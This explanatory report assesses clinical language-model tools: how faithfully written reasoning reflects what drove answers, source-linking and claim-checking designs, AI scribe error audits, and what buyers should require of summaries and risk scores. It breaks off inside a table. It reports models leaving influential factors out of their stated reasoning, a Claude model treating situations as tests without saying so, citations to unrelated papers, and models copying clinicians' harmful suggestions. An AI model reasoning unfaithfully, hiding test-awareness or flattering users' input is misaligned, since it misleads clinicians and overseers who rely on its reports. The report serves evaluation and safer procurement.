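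If p₁ is the proportion of correct answers with the attribute and p₀ the proportion without it, the attribute must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model is right 50 times in 100 when the description states the patient's sex, and 40 times in 100 when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, depended on sex. If the model's reasoning is faithful, it should give sex as a reason in at least 20% of those 50 answers.

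In the experiment, sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. Using a patient's sex is not necessarily a fault here, since thyroid disease is more common in women and the information made correct answers more likely. But a doctor who read the reasoning would not know that sex had influenced the answer.

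Some researchers had argued that written reasoning becomes reliable when the model can't reach the answer without it. Bürger and colleagues therefore looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer directly. The reasoning still left out attributes that had influenced the answer. They then let the model write its reasoning without the attribute and inserted the attribute only when the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from the attribute changing what the model wrote in its reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. *Thought Branches* (2025) had raised the possibility that a subtle bias accumulates in this way.

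The main results come from a small model, and the largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the findings may not carry over to the leading commercial models. A model could also get a perfect score by listing every attribute as a reason, which would not help a clinician. Because the calculation compares groups of responses, it can't establish whether the explanation for a particular patient is faithful.

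Other studies change patients' demographic details to look for bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test by Purkayastha and colleagues in which adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to medical exam questions. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many answers change when the same question is repeated unchanged. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examines whether such descriptions change the explanations as well as the answers, which is closer to what a reviewing clinician needs to know.

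### Tests that remove a stated reason

Researchers can also remove a reason the model gives from the question and see whether the answer changes. When Afolabi and colleagues blacked out the passage behind each reasoning step, only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi tested six models on 150 medical exam questions, and 23.3% of the clinical concepts the models cited changed the answer when removed.

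The other 77% to 90% of the reasons were not necessarily invented. For example, if a patient has swollen legs, breathlessness when lying flat and fluid on the chest X-ray, a model could use all three signs to diagnose heart failure and still reach the same diagnosis if any one of them were removed. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how many steps the model used.

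Chance can shift the figure the other way. One of the models that Bolla and colleagues tested gave its usual answer in only 73% of repeated runs, so some of its answers would change even with nothing removed. In their worked example of a newborn with a heart defect and a cleft palate, the answer changed when they removed the heart defect, but it also changed in one of three rewordings that kept the facts the same. Two other concepts that they counted as real causes, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, do not appear in their summary of the case, so it is unclear what they removed.

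Bolla and colleagues also found that the cited concepts mattered less often for correct answers (21%) than for incorrect ones (40%). They suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts, but easy questions with several redundant clues would produce the same pattern. The hint tests are more convincing because the researchers know what changed the answer.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used realistic alternative versions of 30 medical questions to measure how much each concept affected a model's answers, and compared this with how often the model's explanations mentioned the concept. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.77, and the other models scored lower. For one question, a model's explanations seldom mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, although this had one of the largest effects on the answer.

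### Incomplete reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because no short text can list every influence. In one example, a model was asked whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would stop the coin, and answered no. After a hint attributed to a professor, it wrote that mercury's viscosity is very low and that the flow would carry the coin along, and answered yes. The reasoning never mentioned the professor, but its argument changed along with the answer.

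This is a fair objection to calling such reasoning a sham. The reasoning helps someone who can check the argument, for instance by looking up the viscosity of mercury, but not someone who needs to know why the model changed its position, such as a developer checking whether a remark in the referral letter is distorting diagnoses.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Developers can try to examine the numbers inside a model as it works instead of relying on its written reasons. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this has become more pressing because newer models do more of their problem-solving without writing it down. Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

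*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of the team's tools, which uses two language models. One turns a model's internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured much of the information in the numbers. With this tool, the researchers found signs that a Claude model was treating some situations as tests without mentioning this in its output. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so they need to be checked with other methods.

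Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a commercial model over the internet. For now, a hospital can ask its supplier about the tools, but its clinicians can't use them to check a summary.

### "Poor adherence" as a report and as an argument

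In the invented case, a formula calculates the 32% from earlier admissions, age and creatinine. Suppose the hospital adds a language model that reads the notes and writes "High risk because of poor adherence" beside the score. Anyone with the list of inputs can see that this is a false account of the calculation, because the formula has no input for adherence.

If a language model had produced the 32% itself from the notes, there would be no such list. (Whether to trust that number as a probability is a separate question.) A developer could test the model's explanation by deleting every reference to adherence from a copy of the notes and running the model many times, but a doctor can't do that during a discharge. If the estimate stayed at about 32%, the explanation would probably be a false account of how the model reached the number, though another passage might have supplied the same information.

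The doctor can, however, treat "poor adherence" as an argument about the patient. The argument depends on two claims, that the patient misses doses and that missing them makes readmission more likely. The doctor can check the first by looking at the pharmacy's dispensing dates, reading the notes and asking the patient, and the second by consulting a heart failure guideline. The only sign of missed medicine in this record is the gap in apixaban, which the team ordered because of a procedure. The doctor can therefore reject the argument after a minute or two of checking, without knowing how the model works.

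The patient may instead answer that they skip their diuretic on days when they have to travel. The argument is then sound, and the doctor can arrange a different dosing time, even though adherence did not affect the 32%. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the general point that a model can be complete and correct even when its stated reasoning did not cause its answer.

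A false report can still mislead a doctor who has checked the argument. A doctor who believes the 32% already accounts for the missed diuretic may accept that figure, even though the formula ignored adherence and the patient's real risk may be higher. Checking the argument also covers only the reasons stated in it. If the sentence leaves out creatinine, a doctor can confirm every detail about adherence and still miss that the creatinine result is six weeks old.

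Causal claims in a model's reasons also warrant suspicion. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four recent models business statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed this out in 92% to 100% of their responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. A follow-up request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71% to 100% of cases. Asking for the main reason behind a patient's risk is also a practical request, so a hospital could add a similar follow-up to the prompt and test whether it works on clinical text.

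### Persuasive explanations

Doctors are less likely to check an argument that sounds right. In *Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023), Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov showed three experienced doctors about 500 sets of patient complaints, each with a diagnosis and an explanation by GPT-3.5. The doctors later saw mostly the same cases without the explanations. All three accepted more diagnoses with an explanation. One accepted 38 diagnoses only with the explanation and 11 only without it. For the other two, the counts were 39 versus 17 and 48 versus 7.

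Many of the explanations contained errors, such as symptoms that the patient had not reported or invented links between a symptom and a disease. Among the 388 cases in which all three doctors accepted the diagnosis, at least two doctors flagged an error in 5% of the explanations, and at least one did in 30%. Errors that only one doctor flagged were often real, and the other two had missed them. A hospital that relies on a single reader should therefore expect that reader to miss some errors.

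The researchers asked GPT-3.5 why the complaints fitted the diagnosis, so it justified whatever diagnosis they gave it. In another stage, they replaced the treating doctors' diagnoses with ones from a separate program, and the two matched in only 131 of 500 cases. One of the three doctors accepted both the original and the replacement in 422 of 499 cases, which means accepting two different diagnoses for the same complaints at least 291 times. The persuasive explanations did little to help this doctor tell the diagnoses apart, although several diagnoses can be reasonable when a doctor has only a list of complaints.

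The study used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and did not test whether explanations lead doctors to accept diagnoses that are known to be wrong. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but its explanations may be more convincing when they are wrong. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite the study as a reason to evaluate persuasiveness and clinical correctness separately.

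### Models that repeat what clinicians tell them

An explanation can also sound right because it repeats the doctor's own opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received the same case with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

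The share of runs in which the model named at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis appeared in the models' lists 20.4 percentage points more often, but some of that gain came from copying the expert's list, which contained it.

When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models found it less often than they had alone, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely fell. The misleading lists also included next steps that could harm the patient. On average, the models repeated 58% of the steps that clinicians had rated mildly harmful and 32% of those rated potentially fatal.

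Running a model 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced these figures to 22% and 5%. In tests with three models, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also restored accuracy lost to misleading input, while keeping the benefit of good input. As a simpler precaution, a doctor who wants a second opinion can ask for the model's view before typing their own.

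That precaution doesn't remove opinions that are already in the record. In the invented patient's notes, a nurse might have written "?not taking tablets" on the first day, before anyone knew that the team had ordered the gap in apixaban. A language model that reads the note could return "poor adherence" as its own finding, and the family doctor would then seem to have two independent sources for one early guess. A link from the model's sentence to the nurse's note would show the doctor where the finding came from and that the nurse had written it with a question mark.

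## Specifying what a generated summary must show

A source link connects a generated statement to the passage in the record or literature that the module presents as its basis, such as the nurse's note behind "poor adherence". A statement has support when the passage, read in context, establishes it. A buyer has to specify links and support separately, because software can link a statement to a real passage that doesn't establish it.

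Even a supported statement may be a poor basis for a decision. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions: whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the intended use. A note from two years ago may fully support the statement "takes apixaban" but be inadequate for deciding what to prescribe today.

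### Links to a document, a passage or a sentence

If the line "apixaban stopped" in a summary links to a four-page ward-round note as a whole, the doctor has to search the note for the supporting passage. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifiable by Construction* that citations in AI answers usually work this way, pointing to a whole web page, paper or guideline section, and that readers often take the mere presence of a citation as proof.

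A sentence link highlights a single line, such as "Apixaban held before procedure", which takes a few seconds to read. But the next line might be "Restart tomorrow evening if no bleeding", and a doctor who sees only the highlighted sentence will miss it. A passage link shows both lines. For clinical notes, a passage with the closest-matching sentence highlighted probably works best, because the meaning of a line often depends on the lines around it.

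These links show where a statement came from, but the doctor also needs to know whether it is still true. If a colleague recorded the restart in a different note two days later, even a correct link to the first note won't show it. For medicines, a summary therefore also needs a link to the latest mention of the drug anywhere in the record.

### Recording the source during generation

The simplest way to link a summary to its sources is to tell the model to cite them as it writes. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course*, which tests question answering over hospital notes, compares this with two alternatives. In one, the model writes the answer first and then adds citations. In the other, it receives a chosen set of source sentences and writes the answer only from those. When a model generates its own citations, it predicts them token by token, like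 the rest of its text, so other software has to confirm that each cited passage exists.

*Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter design for summaries of several documents. The software first extracts claims from each document and records exactly where the text behind each claim starts and ends. It then groups matching claims, selects the ones to include, rewrites them as prose and checks the result. Each claim keeps these positions throughout, so every summary sentence can be traced to a short, specific passage.

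That design doesn't guarantee that the linked source supports the summary either. The extraction step can misread a passage, and the grouping step can treat different claims as the same. If the software groups "apixaban held" with "apixaban stopped", it may write "stopped" in the summary and link it to a passage containing "held".

*AgenticSum* (Piya and Beheshti, 2026) instead uses a signal from inside the model. As a language model writes each token, it gives different weights, called attention, to pieces of the earlier text. The score is the share of attention that falls on the source notes rather than on the summary so far. A low score suggests that the model is mostly continuing its own prose, and a high score suggests that it drew on the notes. But a model can give heavy weight to the word "held" in the notes and still write "stopped", so *AgenticSum* adds a separate check of entailment,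 meaning that the statement must be true if the notes are.

### Matching sentences afterwards

Other systems look for the source sentence after the model has written the summary. The click-to-inspect interface that Parambath and colleagues tested does this in four steps:

1. The summariser keeps a record of which note each summary sentence came from. It never combines several notes in one sentence.
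2. The software splits that note into sentences. An embedding model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The software compares the summary sentence with every sentence in the note, using cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
4. It links the summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note. If the similarity is 0.70 or more, it categorises the summary sentence as "verified". Otherwise the sentence counts as "unverified", although the link still works.

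The team chose the 0.70 threshold by having clinicians review matches and did not validate it statistically. The 46 participants gave a high usability score, but this doesn't test the threshold because the study didn't measure how well they detected errors or how long they took to verify a statement. Parambath and colleagues say the matching still needs testing on more varied records. All three hold equity in the company that developed the interface.

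In this system, "verified" means that two sentences are similar, and sentences can be similar while disagreeing about the one thing that matters. The formula for cosine similarity is:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists of numbers. The formula multiplies them item by item, adds up the results, and divides by their lengths. A real list has hundreds of numbers without obvious meanings, but an invented example with three can show the problem. Suppose the first number measures how much a sentence is about anticoagulants, the second how much it is about the procedure, and the third whether treatment has ended (positive) or is continuing (negative).

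| Sentence | Invented numbers | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: "Apixaban was stopped before the procedure" | 3, 2, 1 | – |
| Note: "Apixaban was held before the procedure" | 3, 2, −1 | 12 / 14 = 0.86 |
| Later note: "Anticoagulation restarted, no bleeding" | 2, 0, −2 | 4 / 10.6 = 0.38 |

The summary and the first note differ on whether treatment has ended but match on everything else. The similarity of 0.86 is well above the threshold of 0.70, so the software links "stopped" to "held" and marks the line as verified. A threshold of 0.90 would reject this match, but also many correct statements that are worded differently from the note.

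The sentence about the restart gets a low score because its wording has little in common with the summary's. In the system that Parambath and colleagues tested, it might get no score, because the software searches only the note that the summary sentence came from.

The link still has some value. A doctor who clicks on it will see the word "held" and, if they know this means a pause, may look for the restart. The "verified" category is dangerous, especially if a product shows it to clinicians, because it gives them a reason not to click.

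### Checking each claim against the record

A support check goes further and tests whether the record establishes the statement. The best-known system for doing this with patient records is VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested on summaries of hospital stays. The software splits a summary into statements and the patient's notes into facts, using either whole sentences or single claims. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts. A language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly supported) or not addressed.

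According to one generated summary, a patient was intubated "due to worsening septic shock". VeriFact labelled this claim not supported, because the notes gave a procedure as the reason for the intubation. Similarity matching could easily have passed the sentence, since both the intubation and the shock appear in the notes.

To evaluate VeriFact, three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements from the records of 100 patients. The majority vote set the reference label, and statements on which all three disagreed were reviewed further. For generated summaries, VeriFact agreed with the reference label on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Pairs of clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of single claims.

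Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore outperforms the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software, because two clinicians who each make some mistakes will agree with each other less often than either agrees with the right answer. If there were only two labels and clinicians' mistakes were independent, 84.7% agreement between pairs on sentences would mean that each clinician was right about 92% of the time. For single claims, the figure would be about 94%. By this rough estimate, VeriFact matches a typical clinician on sentences and does somewhat worse on single claims.

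Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a checker handles unsupported statements, which matter most. Most statements in a generated summary are supported. If 90% were, a checker that approved everything would agree with clinicians 90% of the time. Among statements that at least one of the three clinicians had labelled as not supported, pairs of clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, as would happen if one clinician usually objected and the other two did not. A hospital that wants to know how many unsupported statements such a checker catches should therefore ask for that number separately, and ask how the reference labels were decided.

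Those tests used Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that is now old. The August 2026 release of the dataset, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), contains 13,070 statements and adds results from newer models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI scribes, gives the best agreement in the final published study as 93.2%, so the newer models have made little difference to this figure.

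Breaking text into claims creates new errors. One summary listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The software turned this into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye. The software also can't check a claim it never extracts, and *FactEHR* (Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) found that models vary widely in how many facts they extract from clinical notes and how accurate those facts are.

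Automatic checking is still attractive because manual checking is slow. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours in total, and each took nearly two and a half minutes per statement on average. But a label from a second model is another model output that clinicians have to take on trust, so it doesn't by itself let them review a summary. The label becomes useful to them when the screen also shows the passages it is based on.

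### Citations that don't support their statements

Some clinical modules cite medical literature as well as the patient's record. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested such citations with SourceCheckup, a tool that breaks an answer into statements, retrieves the cited sources and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Across 800 medical questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported, depending on the model. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

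Some of the worst failures come from models that cite from memory. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) asked three models to cite PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for every claim about 36 rare-disease scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but only 15.3% of the 577 different PubMed ID numbers it produced led to relevant papers. Another 78.9% led to real papers in unrelated fields, and 5.9% led to nothing. A doctor who checks only that a cited paper exists would accept the citations to unrelated fields.

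Zhang and colleagues gave recent models a much easier task. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions using sections that software had already retrieved from four clinical guidelines. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a language model judged whether it supported the claim.

| Model | Claims with a word-for-word quotation | Claims with at least partial support | Claims with full support |
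|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

A supplier could advertise the same answers from Claude Opus 5 as 98% or 37% supported, depending on which column it chose. The quotation usually established part of a claim but not every detail. For example, one claim was that a pregnant patient should take low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation did not include when to start.

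Most of these claims were probably not made up. When Zhang and colleagues searched everything Claude Opus 5 had read, they found full support for 85.1% of its claims. The quotations were too short, which is a problem for a doctor checking the claims, but a different problem from hallucination. Most of the models did somewhat better when told explicitly that quotations must support every point, so a hospital can ask its supplier to try this. The same model judged support, filtered the claims and retrieved the guideline sections, though its judgements of support agreed well with those of two of the researchers.

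Definitions of support vary in other ways. Ahmed and colleagues built a system that takes its citations from a database instead of the model's memory. They report 99% agreement between claims and sources, but they counted every claim that the source did not contradict. The abstracts directly established only 53% of the 200 claims audited. A specification should therefore require the linked passage to establish the whole statement, and count partial support as a failure.

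### Errors that a good link leaves hidden

VeriFact checks only what the summary says, so, like a link, it cannot reveal a missing penicillin allergy. Asking another language model whether anything is missing works badly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to the scribe audit, tested this with pairs of notes that differed by one error. Eight versions of an AI judge gave the faulty note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

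The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without one. If those rates held in practice and 15% of notes had an omission, then in 1,000 notes the check would catch about 55 of the 150 notes with omissions, miss 95 and raise about 53 false alarms. Even that version usually failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading.

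A summary can also mislead through emphasis, even when the source supports every sentence. It might open with the patient's improved breathing and planned discharge, and leave two high potassium results to the last line. Sometimes a change of emphasis alters the advice. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, the clinician described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that needed urgent contact, but the AI scribe attached it to the instruction about booking a routine appointment. A link to the original words would expose the change, but the generated sentence looks harmless, so readers have little reason to click.

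A summary that combines several notes can also make a causal claim that none of them contains. Suppose one note contains "apixaban held for procedure" and another contains "minor bleeding at the site". A summariser might write "apixaban stopped because of bleeding". The doctor could follow links to both notes and find the apixaban in one and the bleeding in the other, but would find no statement in either that the bleeding was the reason for stopping the drug.

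*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes an interface that might help. The background colour of each summary sentence shows how well the documents support it. Opening a sentence reveals its individual claims, and another panel shows where the evidence for each claim lies across the documents. This would help the doctor only if the software treated the "because" as a separate claim.

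Finally, a summary can copy an error from the record. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true, including mistakes that clinicians have since corrected. If staff have pasted an incorrect "no known allergies" from an old letter into six later notes, a support check will find seven passages that agree. Errors in clinicians' notes are common enough to matter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports an audit of 98 reference notes from two public collections of consultations. By a strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

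A link can help with a copied error if it shows the date and author of the original entry. The doctor can then see that seven passages trace back to one old letter.

### How often generated notes and summaries are wrong

Published error rates vary so much that a single percentage is almost meaningless without an explanation of how the errors were counted. The audit by Fox and colleagues measured both the errors and the effect of the counting method. In June and August 2026, the team ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations included British recordings with real doctors and actor patients, American clinic visits and scenarios that the team wrote.

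One AI model searched the notes and flagged 13,678 possible errors. A filter for importance left 5,898, which two models from different companies tried to refute, with a third settling disagreements. After this review, 618 errors remained, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in real use might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained at least one error.

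The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One scribe halved a dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could stop a patient with a heart attack from getting aspirin. Other notes described physical examinations during telephone calls, or listed a planned heart tracing as already done.

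Fox and colleagues then gave a sample of the proposed errors to the same reviewing model with a more lenient instruction. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in the sample had an error.

Two clinicians reviewed small samples of the results. They upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw that had met the strict standard, which suggests that the 31.3% figure includes few false alarms. But they also upheld all 13 rejected errors that were mixed in. The standard may have excluded many real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a possible error.

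Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) counted sentences instead of notes in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Fox and colleagues quote that paper's rates and collect others from studies led by Taylor, Palm, Bergman and Kernberg. The table also includes the emergency-visit study from the opening section, because most of the other evidence comes from consultation notes.

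| Study | Text | Who counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes from three commercial scribes | AI models with a strict instruction, plus samples reviewed by clinicians | Any error in 31.3% of notes, an omission in 15.4% |
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences in consultation notes by a language model | 50 doctors | Hallucination in 1.47% of note sentences, omission of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
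| Taylor and colleagues | 356 AI-drafted notes in real use | Physicians, on their own notes | Omission in 18% of notes |
| Palm and colleagues | One supplier's scribe, compared with physicians' notes | A single yes-or-no rating | Hallucination in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes |
| Bergman and colleagues | One supplier's scribe, 385 consultations | An automated reviewer, then clinicians without help | Errors in 24.4% of notes by the first method, 6.2% by the second |
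| Kernberg and colleagues | Notes by ChatGPT-4 from transcripts | Human reviewers | Omissions were 86.3% of all errors |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits | Human reviewers | Omission in 47% of summaries, hallucination in 42% |

Some of these differences come from the unit of counting. At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors occurred independently, which is much closer to the rates per note in the other rows. Kernberg and colleagues' 86.3% describes the mix of errors and does not show how many notes were affected.

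There is less evidence on summaries of long records, where the model has more to leave out. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025) compared summaries of hospital stays written by physicians with those written by a model built into the electronic record. The model's summaries were at least as complete and needed less editing, but they contained more confabulations (invented content), so a reviewer would have more false statements to find.

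Suppliers may offer quality ratings instead of error counts. A common instrument, PDQI-9, has raters score a clinical note on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. PDSQI-9 adapts it to AI summaries of several notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice with PDQI-9. The correlation between raters was 0.07, so one rater's score barely predicted another's.

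Training and clearer definitions might improve on that result. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* uses 200 patient summaries to explore whether language models can apply PDSQI-9 in place of people. Automated ratings can introduce different errors, however. Ahmad and colleagues found that an AI judge had given some cancer summaries low scores for completeness mainly because they did not repeat the patient's name after the first sentence.

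Averages can also hide rare but serious errors. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, generated notes averaged 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, while physicians' notes averaged 4.90 and 4.50. A buyer can't tell from these scores whether the difference comes from slightly clumsy wording in every note or dangerous omissions in a few. Ratings are a reasonable way to compare readability, but they don't replace a count of specific errors.

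### Requirements a buyer can test

A hospital can turn this into six requirements. The third column of the table applies each one to the invented patient, assuming that the team held apixaban on 3 March and restarted it on 5 March.

| Requirement | Test before purchase | What the hospital doctor would see |
|---|---|---|
| **Passage-level links.** Each clinical statement opens the passage behind it. Each medicine also links to its latest mention in the record. | Two clinicians judge 100 statements from summaries of the hospital's own records. The passage must establish the whole statement. | "Apixaban stopped" opens the note that says "held" and the later note about the restart. |
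| **Marked inferences.** The summary marks any cause, reason or diagnosis that no note states. | Staff list every such statement in 50 summaries and search the notes for each one. | "Because of bleeding" carries a mark, since no note gives that reason. |
| **Dates and authors.** Each linked passage shows when the event happened, who recorded it and when. | Staff check 100 links, including some to text that clinicians have copied from older notes. | "Held 3 March, restarted 5 March", with the names of the doctors who wrote the entries. |
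| **Visible conflicts.** When records disagree about an allergy, medicine or result, the summary shows both versions. | Staff plant contradictions in 60 test records. | An old letter with "no known allergies" appears beside the penicillin entry. |
| **A list of records not read.** The screen names any document that the software left out, and the period that the summary covers. | Staff add scanned letters, very long records and notes written minutes before the summary. | If the summariser ran before the team wrote the restart note, the list includes that note. |
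| **Separate checks.** The software displays allergies, current medicines and pending results directly from the record and compares them with the summary. | Staff delete one of these items from the text of 60 test summaries. | Penicillin appears beside the summary, with a warning that the text omits it. |

The number of tests limits what a good result can prove. If a module passes all 100 tests of a requirement, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. As a rule of thumb, when every test passes, the upper limit is three divided by the number of tests. A hospital may want several hundred tests for allergies, which is practical because software can delete an allergy from a test summary and check that the warning appears.

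The tests should also include near misses, such as "held" changed to "stopped", "possible reaction" changed to "allergy" and "ECG planned" changed to "ECG done". A system that relies on similarity will probably catch completely invented statements but miss these. If the product displays a "verified" label, the contract should define "verified" as fully supported and require the supplier to report how many of the planted errors received the label.

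Separate checks deserve priority because they don't rely on the language model to detect its own omissions. Ordinary software can copy the allergy list onto the screen and search the summary for each item. It will sometimes raise a false alarm, for example when the summary contains "amoxicillin reaction" and the list contains "penicillin", but a clinician can resolve that in seconds. The same method works for pending results. If the ward takes a new creatinine sample on the morning of discharge, the laboratory system shows the result as outstanding even if no note mentions it.

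The lists in the record can also be wrong. If nobody updated the medication list after the procedure, it may still show apixaban as held, and the separate check will miss the summary's error. The requirement to show conflicts therefore has to cover free-text notes as well as lists. It also has to be selective, because a long record contains many small disagreements about dates and symptoms, and a summary that showed them all would be as hard to read as the notes. Showing only conflicts about allergies, medicines and results keeps the summary manageable but leaves out some important contradictions about diagnoses.

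A good summary has to interpret the record to some extent, but a clinician who sees every second sentence marked as an inference will stop noticing the marks. The hospital can have the supplier remove most inferences from the text and mark only the few that a reader would want, such as a likely reason for a change of treatment.

A family doctor who receives the summary as a letter can't open its links, so its text has to include the evidence for every change of medicine. The family doctor would read "apixaban held 3 March for procedure, restarted 5 March" rather than "apixaban stopped". After that would come the sentence from the ward note and the name of the doctor who wrote it. The allergy list and any pending results would come directly from the hospital's record, with the date the software copied them.

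## Specifying what a risk score must show

A risk score has no source passage to link to. Its specification must cover the details a doctor can check for one patient and the committee's results for groups of patients, which the doctor also needs to see.

### What belongs beside the number

The table lists seven items for a specification. In its example, the invented patient leaves hospital on 10 March, and the hospital offers a nurse visit to patients who score 30% or more.

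| Item | What the screen could show | What it lets the clinician detect |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time horizon | "Unplanned readmission to any hospital within 30 days" | Use of the score for another purpose, such as judging the risk of death |
| Population | "Adults treated for heart failure. Not tested in patients on dialysis" | A patient whom the score doesn't fit |
| Input values with dates | "Creatinine 160 µmol/L, 27 January" | An old or wrong value |
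| Missing or estimated inputs | "Earlier admissions: this hospital only" | A gap, or a value that the software filled in |
| Local calibration | "Of 200 patients here with scores near 32%, 22% returned" | Percentages that are too high or too low at this hospital |
| Uncertainty | "Plausible range 25% to 40%" | A score too imprecise to decide the matter alone |
| Intended action | "At 30% or more, offer a nurse visit within a week" | Use of the score for a decision that nobody tested it for |

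Scores with similar names can count different events. The LACE index, which van Walraven, Dhalla and colleagues published in 2010, predicts death or unplanned readmission within 30 days, so its percentages will be higher than those of a score that counts only readmissions.

The date of the creatinine result matters because a typical result would put the patient's risk at 26%, below the threshold for a nurse visit. If the result were missing, the patient could also score 26% without anyone having tested the kidneys, because software often replaces a missing value with a typical one. The screen has to mark the value as estimated, or the doctor will take it for a measurement.

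The 32% reflects uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. The range of 25% to 40% reflects uncertainty about the 32% itself, and it will be wide if the developer had data on few similar patients. This range includes the threshold, so a small difference between two patients' scores is a poor reason to visit one and not the other. A range calculated from the developer's data also won't account for differences between the developer's hospitals and this one.

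Showing all seven items at once could clutter the screen. The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available. The first line could give the outcome, the action and any input that is old, missing or estimated, with the rest one click away.

### What a threshold does to 1,000 patients

Suppose the hospital discharges 1,000 patients and 180 of them return within 30 days. The 30% threshold has a sensitivity of 60%, meaning it flags 60% of the patients who return. Its specificity is 80%, so it leaves 80% of the other patients unflagged.

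| | Readmitted | Not readmitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
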